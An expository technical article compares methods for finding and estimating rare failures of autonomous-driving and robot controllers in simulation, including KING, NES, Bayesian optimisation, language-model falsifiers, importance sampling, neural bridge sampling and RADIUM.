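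This approximation biases the gradient. If the other vehicle brakes, the gap shrinks according to the first term, although a controller that reacts well would brake too. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the missing term to matter more for such controllers.

The experiments with KING used 80 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, each with one, two or four other vehicles. The tested controller planned from a bird's-eye view of the scene and could react throughout the 20-second run, unlike the planners in AdvSim. Each of the other vehicles had two controls at each of 80 time steps, so a search had 160, 320 or 640 parameters. A search succeeded if the tested car crashed while the other vehicles stayed on the road and did not hit one another. Each method had 180 seconds of computing time per route.

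| Method | 160 parameters | 320 parameters | 640 parameters | Overall | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 1.9 |
| KING with both terms | 81.3% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 3.3 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 1.4 |
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 1.4 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 1.7 |
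| SimBA (one direction at a time) | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 1.4 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% | 4.4 |

KING has a large lead, but a more accurate gradient doesn't explain it. The version with both gradient terms did slightly worse because each iteration took longer. Random search is a strong competitor on the easier routes. It took about ten seconds on average, or roughly seven simulations, to reach collisions in half of the cases, and with one other vehicle it reached that mark slightly faster than KING. The derivatives helped on the remaining routes.

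Bayesian optimisation did no better than random search here, although it clearly performed best in AdvSim. The two studies differ in many ways, but this result is what one would expect if Bayesian optimisation's advantage depends on having few parameters.

KING can also attack a controller whose sensors have no derivatives. Hanselmann and colleagues ran it on TransFuser, which drives from camera images and LiDAR. With four other vehicles in the scene, they found collisions on at least 80% of routes. For both controllers, a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the scene could not avoid a crash in about 20% of the cases.

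Retraining the bird's-eye-view controller on a mixture of ordinary driving and avoidable crashes reduced its collision rate on held-out crash scenarios from 100% to 28.6%, compared with 57.1% after further training on ordinary driving alone. On hand-written intersection scenarios, which KING had not produced, retraining on the mixture reduced the rate from 17.5% to 8.1%, while further training on ordinary driving did not help. This is better evidence for retraining than AdvSim's, because the improvement carried over to scenarios from another source.

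### What Bandit-TD's failure means for NES

Bandit-TD is the only method in the KING comparison that follows a gradient estimated from scores, and it did far worse than random search. Its slow iterations explain little of the gap. Bandit-TD completed about 41 iterations in the 180 seconds, while random search completed about 130, but each Bandit-TD iteration takes about as long as three ordinary simulations, so it probably ran about as many simulations as the others. Even with only a third of the time, random search would have completed more than 40 iterations, and it needed about seven to solve half of the cases, which Bandit-TD never did.

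The number of parameters explains more. If Bandit-TD had spent its whole budget on one gradient, with one pair per iteration, the cosine similarity between its estimate and the true gradient would have been about 0.47 with 160 parameters, 0.34 with 320 and 0.23 with 640. Its collision rate also fell as the number of parameters grew. But a poor gradient estimate should at worst make the search resemble a random walk, and random search did much better than Bandit-TD's 29.6%. Something else probably kept Bandit-TD near its harmless starting scene, such as a small step size or updates that sent the other vehicles off the road.

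KING sets each control separately at each of 80 steps, which also makes estimation harder. If a search adds an independent random acceleration with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² at each step, the changes largely cancel, and the vehicle typically ends up about 13 m from where it would have been. A steady 0.5 m/s² over the same 20 seconds would move it 100 m. Describing each control by five points and interpolating between them would reduce the 160 parameters to ten and produce larger, smoother movements. KING has less need for this because it computes all 160 derivatives in one backward pass.

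KING did not test plain NES, and its Bandit-TD result is not a reliable substitute. In AdvSim, NES found more collisions than Bandit-TD, though with four times the queries. KING's CMA-ES result is more relevant because CMA-ES also adapts a Gaussian from scored samples. It succeeded in 164 of the 240 cases, compared with 160 for random search. NES would probably not have done much better with 130 simulations and hundreds of parameters, but KING's results don't indicate how it would do with thousands of simulations.

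In the AdvSim scene with the bus and the pedestrian, KING would miss the effect of the bus. The distance between the car and the pedestrian does not depend directly on the bus's position. The bus affects it only through what the planner sees, and KING drops that term, so the gradient with respect to the bus would be zero. NES scores complete runs, so it could detect the effect if some of the perturbed bus paths changed the outcome.

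### Current scenario generators and falsification tools

Recent work on driving scenarios has mostly moved to other methods. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes searches that use reinforcement learning, importance sampling or fuzzing, and generative traffic models that testers steer towards dangerous situations. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* points out that optimisation methods can produce unrealistic movements without good constraints. Generative traffic models address this problem by starting from realistic traffic. *SaFeR* (2026) resamples the output of such a model within a limited distance of normal driving. Its comparisons include gradient-based optimisation and a diffusion model, but not NES.

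Bayesian optimisation is still used for scenarios with few parameters. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) reports that the method found a motion planner's failure regions with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than a full grid. But a full grid is easy to beat, because the number of simulations it needs multiplies with every added parameter.

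The yearly ARCH competition offers a broader comparison, although its systems are mostly simpler than a self-driving car. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes seven tools, each with ten runs per rule and at most 1,500 simulations per run. The tools' methods include simulated annealing, automata learning, decision trees and Bayesian optimisation. None of the tools uses NES. The closest is ForeSee, which uses CMA-ES for its numerical search.

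The report does not name a winner, but one tool, FReaK, needed very few simulations. It fits a linear approximation to the simulated signals, calculates which states the approximation can reach, and solves for the input that should break the rule by the widest margin. It then runs this input in the real simulator. If the system passes, FReaK adds the result to its data and fits the approximation again.

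The newest competing methods use language models. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier, in which a language model proposes one test at a time. Its prompt contains the rule, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten most recent tests, each with its score, output values and the moment that determined the score. The table compares LLM-Falsifier on six rules with tools from the 2025 competition. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful ones.

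| Rule to break | Uniform random | ForeSee (CMA-ES) | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian optimisation) | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays under 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5 (406) | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (1) |
| Engine speed stays under 4,750 for 10 s | 10 (8) | 7 (136) | 10 (10) | 10 (2) | 10 (1) |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 s after shifting up | 3 (932) | 10 (61) | 6 (1,008) | 10 (2) | 0 |
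| Neural network holds a magnet near its target | 10 (39) | 10 (115) | 10 (367) | 10 (2) | 1 (97) |
| Five cars in a line all keep their distance | 7 (338) | 10 (158) | 10 (232) | 10 (111) | 10 (9) |
| Gap between the last two cars keeps recovering | 0 | 7 (477) | 0 | 10 (177) | 5 (59) |

The budgets again differ. LLM-Falsifier could run only 100 simulations, and Ψ-TaLiRo had to split its 1,500 among all the rules for a system. Even so, ForeSee's score-guided search found failures that random testing missed or rarely hit, such as the one with fourth gear. But on the magnet, which has a learned controller, ForeSee needed three times as many simulations as random testing.

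FReaK succeeds with so few simulations partly because it learns from whole signals over time, while NES and CMA-ES reduce each run to one number. A tester who can record these signals should use them. But FReaK only works if it can fit and solve an approximation of the system, and a camera-driven car in dense traffic is much harder to approximate than a gearbox.

### What a language model adds

LLM-Falsifier matched or beat every 2025 tool on 14 of 21 rules. On six of them, it broke the rule with its first simulation in every run, which a numerical optimiser could do only by luck. Most of the advantage seems to come from knowing what the parameters mean. With a small model, GPT-5-nano, and a prompt containing only numbers, the search took 25.2 simulations on average to exceed the speed limit of 120, and one run in ten failed. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues added the rule and names such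 as "throttle" and "speed" to the prompt, every run succeeded, taking 1.4 simulations on average.

Names can also mislead the model, as on another rule for the line of cars, where the same additions reduced the number of successful runs from ten to five. Neither GPT-5-nano nor the larger GPT-5-mini ever broke the rules for first and fourth gear, and the open-source model gpt-oss-20b broke only the fourth-gear rule, in one run out of ten. The score for these rules takes only a few fixed values, which would make them difficult for NES as well.

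The 2026 competition showed a similar pattern. According to Khandait and colleagues, GLLMPro, the language-model tool that broke the speed rule at once, needed more simulations than uniform random testing on several other rules. For the fourth-gear rule with piecewise-constant inputs, it needed 161 on average, while random testing needed 48. CRLFal, the reinforcement-learning tool, was more consistent. It broke 15 of the 16 rules it attempted for the gearbox and the line of cars in all ten runs, with an average below 54 simulations for each. It chooses inputs during a simulation and receives feedback on each part of the run, so it too uses more information than a final score.

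The language models in these tests date from 2025. Current models may overcome some of these failures, since the larger models did better on most rules in Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison. Computing time could remain a drawback. With GPT-5-mini, each iteration on the gearbox took 82 seconds, and LLM-Falsifier needed 4.7 iterations on average, or more than six minutes, to break one of the gearbox's speed rules. Uniform random testing needed 251 simulations to break the same rule, so it finishes first if a simulation takes less than about 1.5 seconds.

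### Where an estimated gradient should win or lose

In driving, Bayesian optimisation should outperform NES when the test has perhaps 20 parameters or fewer and the budget is under a hundred simulations, because it makes better use of so few simulations. KING's method should also outperform NES when the danger comes mainly from where the other vehicles go, because those vehicles' equations of motion already supply a gradient. If failures are common, random testing finds them before a gradient becomes useful.

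NES is most likely to succeed when a failure depends on what the controller perceives and the tester can run thousands of simulations in parallel. The search should have too many parameters for Bayesian optimisation, but not so many that each gradient estimate is mostly noise. It can exceed that upper limit if only a few directions matter. The score also has to change before the crash, and σ has to be large enough to reach the threshold. These conditions follow from how the estimator works. Neither AdvSim nor KING tested them together.

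The missing experiment is a closed-loop comparison of NES with KING, CMA-ES, Bayesian optimisation and random sampling, with the same score and number of simulations for each. It should include several smoothing scales and vary the number of parameters used to describe the same movements from ten to several hundred. At KING's speed of about 1.4 seconds per simulation, running 2,000 simulations on each of the 80 routes would take about 60 hours on one graphics card for each method and setting.

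## Rare failures, several failure modes and what a failed search shows

Some safety checks give only a yes or no, such as whether a robot fell. Take a flag that is +1 for a safe rollout and −1 for a failure, and let P(x) be the probability that a perturbed test x + σε fails. The smoothed score is then

$$J(x) = 1\cdot\big(1 - P(x)\big) + (-1)\cdot P(x) = 1 - 2P(x)$$

so moving downhill on J is the same as moving uphill on P. Smoothing turns a flag with no slope into a local failure rate that has one, and NES climbs it. The gradient of that rate is

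$$\nabla P(x) = \frac{P(x)}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon \mid x + \sigma\varepsilon \text{ fails}\big]$$

The gradient points from x towards the average failing test nearby, which is the direction the tester wants. But its length is proportional to P(x), so it is close to zero where failures are rare. For the braking car at 20 m/s in fog of 0.4, P is 3.7% at σ = 0.2, 0.17% at σ = 0.1 and about 6 in 100 million at σ = 0.05.

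### When no sample fails

Suppose P(x) is 0.0001 and the tester runs 50 antithetic pairs, or 100 tests. The chance that all of them pass is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The two scores in each pair are then equal, so the gradient estimate is zero. In most of the remaining 1% of batches, a single test fails, and the estimate is at least about 100 times as long as the true gradient. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare large estimates make up for the zeros. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 30,000 tests.

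A larger σ helps if it raises P(x), as it does for the braking car. If the failure region is small in many parameters, no σ will make failures common.

The simplest remedy is a graded score, but some outcomes, such as whether a software agent deleted important data, have no natural margin. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, keep the yes-or-no definition of the event and guide their search with a separate, differentiable signal. They used this method to estimate probabilities as low as about one in a billion for rare language-model outputs.

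### Moving the threshold

A graded score also lets the tester replace one rare event with a series of common ones. The cross-entropy method does this in four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tests from the current sampling distribution, which starts as the distribution of tests in ordinary use.
2. Set a temporary threshold at the score that only the worst tenth of the batch falls below, but never lower than the real failure threshold.
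3. Refit the sampling distribution to the tests below the threshold. Give each of them a weight equal to its likelihood in ordinary use divided by its likelihood under the current distribution.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one.

Suppose ordinary tests have normally distributed scores with a mean of 10 m, one in 10,000 fails, and the score is linear in x. The worst tenth score below 6.6 m. Moving the centre of the test distribution to the average of those tests lowers the mean score to 5.3 m and raises the failure rate to 2.5%. A second round raises it to about 35%. Ignoring sampling error, two batches are enough to make failures common, while random testing would take thousands of queries to find one.

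The rank weights of full NES have a similar effect, and neither method works with a flag alone.

### Learning from weaker controllers

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for failures using only a flag for whether each run failed. A controller usually fails much more often early in training, and often in situations similar to those where the finished controller fails. For each training episode, they recorded the starting conditions, the outcome, how far training had got and how much random exploration the controller was using. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure. To find a failure of the finished controller, they drew 1,000 or 10,000 random starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until a run failed.

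They tested five controllers in each of two simulators. In a racing game, where a failure meant hitting a wall, random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to find a failure, and testing with the predictor took five. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, random testing took a median of 110,000 episodes and testing with the predictor took 33. The median speed-up was 198-fold for racing and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The method was 27 times faster on the racing task and 61 times faster on the humanoid in computing time, including the time to train the predictor.

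Random testing of the humanoid would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more episodes than it was trained on. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training was less reliable. It needed a median of about 10,000 episodes and found no failures for one controller, since a controller can learn to handle those particular cases and still have the underlying weakness.

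The search uses only the predictor's ranking of the starting conditions, so the predictor doesn't have to get the failure rate right. The method works only if the weak and strong controllers fail in related ways. If the last stage of training introduces a new kind of failure, the old episodes contain no examples of it.

A tester could also use the predicted risk as a graded score. Since the predictor is a neural network, the tester can compute its exact gradient without any rollouts, so NES would be useful mainly for the final stage, on the real simulator.

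### Measuring how often failures happen

P(x) is the failure rate under a Gaussian that the tester chose, and it can be far from the failure rate in use. In the braking example, P is about 65% with σ = 0.2 at the failing test that the search reached in two steps. But if drivers met fog above 0.6 on 1% of trips and all speeds were equally common, the failure rate in use would be 0.35%.

The local rate is the right quantity when the Gaussian describes real noise, for instance in a camera. Tit, Furon and Rousset estimated this rate for classifiers in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023). They compared methods that use the network's gradient with methods that don't, on a linear model whose failure rate they knew, counting each gradient as two queries. The gradient gave a clear advantage at a failure rate of one in a trillion, but at one in a million the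 advantage was small and disappeared with more queries.

For the rate in use, the tester can correct the sampling with importance sampling. They draw tests zᵢ from a distribution q that produces many failures, then weight each failure by how common that test really is:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{s(z_i) < 0\}\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}$$

Suppose the tester runs 100 braking tests and puts half of them in thick fog instead of the usual 1%. About 18 will fail, and each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 18 × 0.02 / 100 = 0.36%. With 100 ordinary tests, the tester would have a 70% chance of seeing no failures.

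The weights cannot correct for failures that q almost never produces. If low sun caused half of all crashes and the search had found only crashes caused by fog, the estimate would usually be about half the true rate, and the data would not reveal the error. A narrow Gaussian around one failure is therefore a poor choice of q. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a defensive mixture, which draws some of the tests from a distribution that covers the whole range. If 10% of the draws come from p, no weight can exceed 10, and the tester can calculate a high-confidence bound on the failure rate. But a failure type the search missed will appear only in that 10%, so finding it takes ten times as many queries as random testing. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) avoids the problem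 by sampling from p and using a learned classifier only to reduce the variance, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is poor.

Estimating a failure rate is harder than finding a single failure, because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues used the same predictor to estimate failure rates to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability. This took 750 episodes on the racing task and 15,000 on the humanoid task, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 for random testing. These 14-fold and 34-fold gains are far smaller than the gains for finding a single failure.

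In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a self-driving car on a simulated 2 km stretch of California highway with five other vehicles. They learned from recorded traffic how people drive, and x included the starting positions and speeds and 404 weights of the network that drove the other cars. The score was the shortest time to collision during the run. In runs drawn from the learned sampling distribution, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it were 20% faster. These runs produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling.

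The gain in accuracy was smaller and depended on how rare the event was. For a camera-based controller, the estimated rate of times below 0.22 seconds was 5.9 ± 1.8 per 100,000 with 50,000 samples from the learned distribution, and 11.3 ± 4.6 with random sampling. For times below 0.25 seconds, which were several times more common, random sampling had the smaller error. These comparisons don't count the 20,000 additional simulations used to learn the sampling distribution.

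### Bridges from ordinary tests to failures

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the moving threshold with a gradually increasing penalty. They sample tests from a series of densities proportional to

$$p(x)\, e^{-\beta \max(s(x),\,0)}$$

At β = 0, the samples are ordinary tests. As β grows, safe tests become rarer, until nearly all the samples are failures, each appearing in proportion to how often it would occur. The failure probability is a product of ratios between neighbouring densities, and each ratio is close enough to 1 to estimate from a modest sample. A neural network reshapes neighbouring densities so that they overlap more, which makes the estimates of the ratios more accurate.

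The method uses gradients to propose moves that preserve volume, then accepts or rejects each move according to the target density. Simply moving every sample downhill would concentrate many tests in a small region, so the fraction that ended in failure would be a poor estimate of the failure rate. Correcting for that concentration would require second derivatives.

The table gives the relative mean-square error over ten runs, where 1 means the typical error is as large as the failure probability. Every method had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations. Multilevel splitting is a standard method that uses moving thresholds without gradients.

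| System | Failure probability | Random sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 in 100,000 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rocket landing, second design | 24 in 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Racing network A | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing network B | about 0.95 in 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

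The two racing networks had almost the same average reward (903 and 899), but network A failed more than twice as often. Random sampling with the same budget could not distinguish their failure rates. The racing simulator supplies no derivatives, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to its scores and differentiated that. Errors in this model don't bias the result, because the accept-or-reject step uses the real score. A fresh NES estimate would differ at each visit to the same test, which breaks the reversibility that this step requires. A tester could avoid this by fitting a fixed model to saved NES queries.

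### Finding more than one kind of failure

A single descent follows one slope and ends at one failure, and other failures may have quite different causes. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, argue that this also harms retraining, because a controller trained on a narrow set of failures overfits to them. Their method samples failures instead of looking for the worst one. In terms of the safety score, it draws tests from a density proportional to

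$$p(x)\, e^{-\tau h(s(x))}, \qquad h(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s > 0 \\ e^{s} - 1 & \text{if } s \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The first factor is larger for likely tests and the second is larger for severe ones. At τ = 1, a test that is safe by 2 units counts 0.14 times as much as an equally likely test on the edge of failure. A failure counts at most 2.7 times as much as that edge test, so likelihood matters more than severity among failures. The search raises τ from 0 to 1 so samples spread out before they concentrate on failures.

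RADIUM keeps a population of controllers and a population of failing tests. It alternates between sampling controllers that stay close to the original but handle the current failures, and sampling new failures of those controllers.

The version without derivatives proposes a random step and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the density at the new point to the density at the old one. The gradient version also shifts each proposed step along the gradient of the log density, which requires a differentiable simulator and, for controllers that use cameras, a differentiable renderer.

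Dawson and colleagues compared both versions with three other methods in 12 environments, including drone formations in wind, power grids, driving and grasping. The tests had between 4 and 1,280 parameters, and each method had the same number of samples for finding failures and repairing the controller. The method closest to NES was "learning to collide", which searches for failures with REINFORCE.

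In the six environments without cameras, gradient methods generally produced controllers that failed less often on 1,000 random tests. RADIUM without derivatives still beat the learning-to-collide method, and RADIUM with derivatives beat ordinary gradient descent. In the six environments with cameras, gradient descent against the worst failures did no better than learning-to-collide, possibly because objects hiding one another made the renderer's gradients unreliable. Both versions of RADIUM did well there, and the version with derivatives could reject bad steps.

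Using derivatives reduced the number of iterations by up to half, but it made each simulation 2.5 to 4.7 times slower on the driving and drone tasks with cameras. The version without derivatives may be better for those tasks if computing time is the limit.

Failures that RADIUM found in simulation also occurred on a real track, with a one-tenth-scale car carrying a depth camera. Repairing the controller lowered the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6% in simulation and from 25% to 5% on the car. The drop on the car could be chance, because each controller had 20 runs, with five failures before repair and one after.

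Several newer methods produce varied failures by training diffusion models, which turn random noise into samples. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) matched the true distribution of failures better than its baselines on five problems with up to 1,200 dimensions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) generated a wide range of failures at a four-way intersection without external training data.

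*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diffusion model of normal traffic and pushes a few selected vehicles towards a collision, with a penalty for unrealistic behaviour. It treats the tested controller as a black box. Different controllers failed in different ways. A rule-based lane follower collided in 51% of runs, mostly in side collisions, with an average impact speed of 2.1 m/s. A partly learned controller collided in only 26% of runs, but its average impact speed was 19.7 m/s, a difference that counting failures alone would have missed. The rates appear to be counts out of 35, so the smaller differences between collision types mean little.

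### Adversaries that react

Learned adversaries can find failures that would be hard to describe with a fixed list of test parameters. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to make a four-legged robot fall. At every time step, this network receives the same observations as the controller and chooses the next disturbance. For a simple walking controller, 1,000 random trials of each of four standard push tests caused no falls, while the trained adversary made the robot fall every time with pushes in the same range. Three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics made the robot fall when given five minutes each with a joystick.

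The adversary also defeated a much stronger controller, which a team had used to win a robotics competition held underground. The attack varied the speed commands and added errors of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its orientation. It also worked on the real robot. Errors of almost 3° occur in normal walking. The attack failed when the errors were limited to 2°.

Shi and colleagues found that an adversary trained only to lower the controller's reward made the robot walk badly but never made it fall. Rewarding the adversary for causing falls worked, and adding smaller rewards for tilting, shaking and overloading the motors made training two to three times faster. Each training run still settled on one kind of attack. They found others by changing the rewards, which produced self-collisions and an overloaded knee motor.

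### When the search finds nothing

If a search uses up its budget without finding a failure, the tester knows that the tests it ran were safe but has no bound on the failure probability. On the braking car, for example, descent with exact derivatives finds no failure, although 14% of the allowed range fails. Ten random tests would have a 78% chance of finding one.

Random tests can bound the failure rate because the tester knows how they were drawn. If n independent tests from ordinary use all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 2,000 passing tests put it below 0.15%. The 2,000 queries of an NES search give no such bound, because they cluster around a path that earlier scores determined. But the bound from random tests covers only random conditions, and the quadruped's simple controller survived those too.

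Restarting from random tests helps when failures lie in several places. If 1% of starting points lead the search to a particular failure, 50 restarts have a 39% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires about 300 restarts. At 400 queries per search, that is 120,000 rollouts. If 50 restarts find no failure, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 6% of starting points lead this search to one. If the starting points also came from ordinary use and the tester ran each one unmodified before searching, the same bound applies to the failure rate in ordinary use. Those 50 initial tests are enough to establish that second bound, and the other 19,950 queries don't tighten it.

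All the restarts also share the same parameters, score, σ and simulator, so no number of restarts will find a failure that depends on something outside x. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this on the simple walking controller. They first allowed sideways pushes from one side only, then retrained the controller on the successful attacks. A new adversary that could push from either side made the robot fall again, mostly with pushes from the newly allowed side. When they retrained the stronger controller, new attacks failed even with orientation errors of up to 5°. This result is encouraging, but it applies only to those disturbances and that way of training an adversary.

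A search that finds no failures is still evidence against a fault if the method usually finds failures that exist. The tester can measure how often it does by running the same search on earlier versions of the controller with known failures, or on copies with deliberately added faults. Suppose the search finds the failure in 80% of these cases, and the tester initially thought the new controller was equally likely to have a comparable fault or none. Finding no failures then lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 17%. This estimate assumes that a fault in the new controller would be about as easy to find as those in the test cases, and it doesn't measure how often the fault would cause a failure.

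Only formal verification can prove that there are no failures, and the proof covers only the conditions it assumes. Sinha and colleagues tested a controller that drives a car up a hill. Other researchers had proved that it would succeed from every starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. When the car started with a tiny random speed, the controller failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs.
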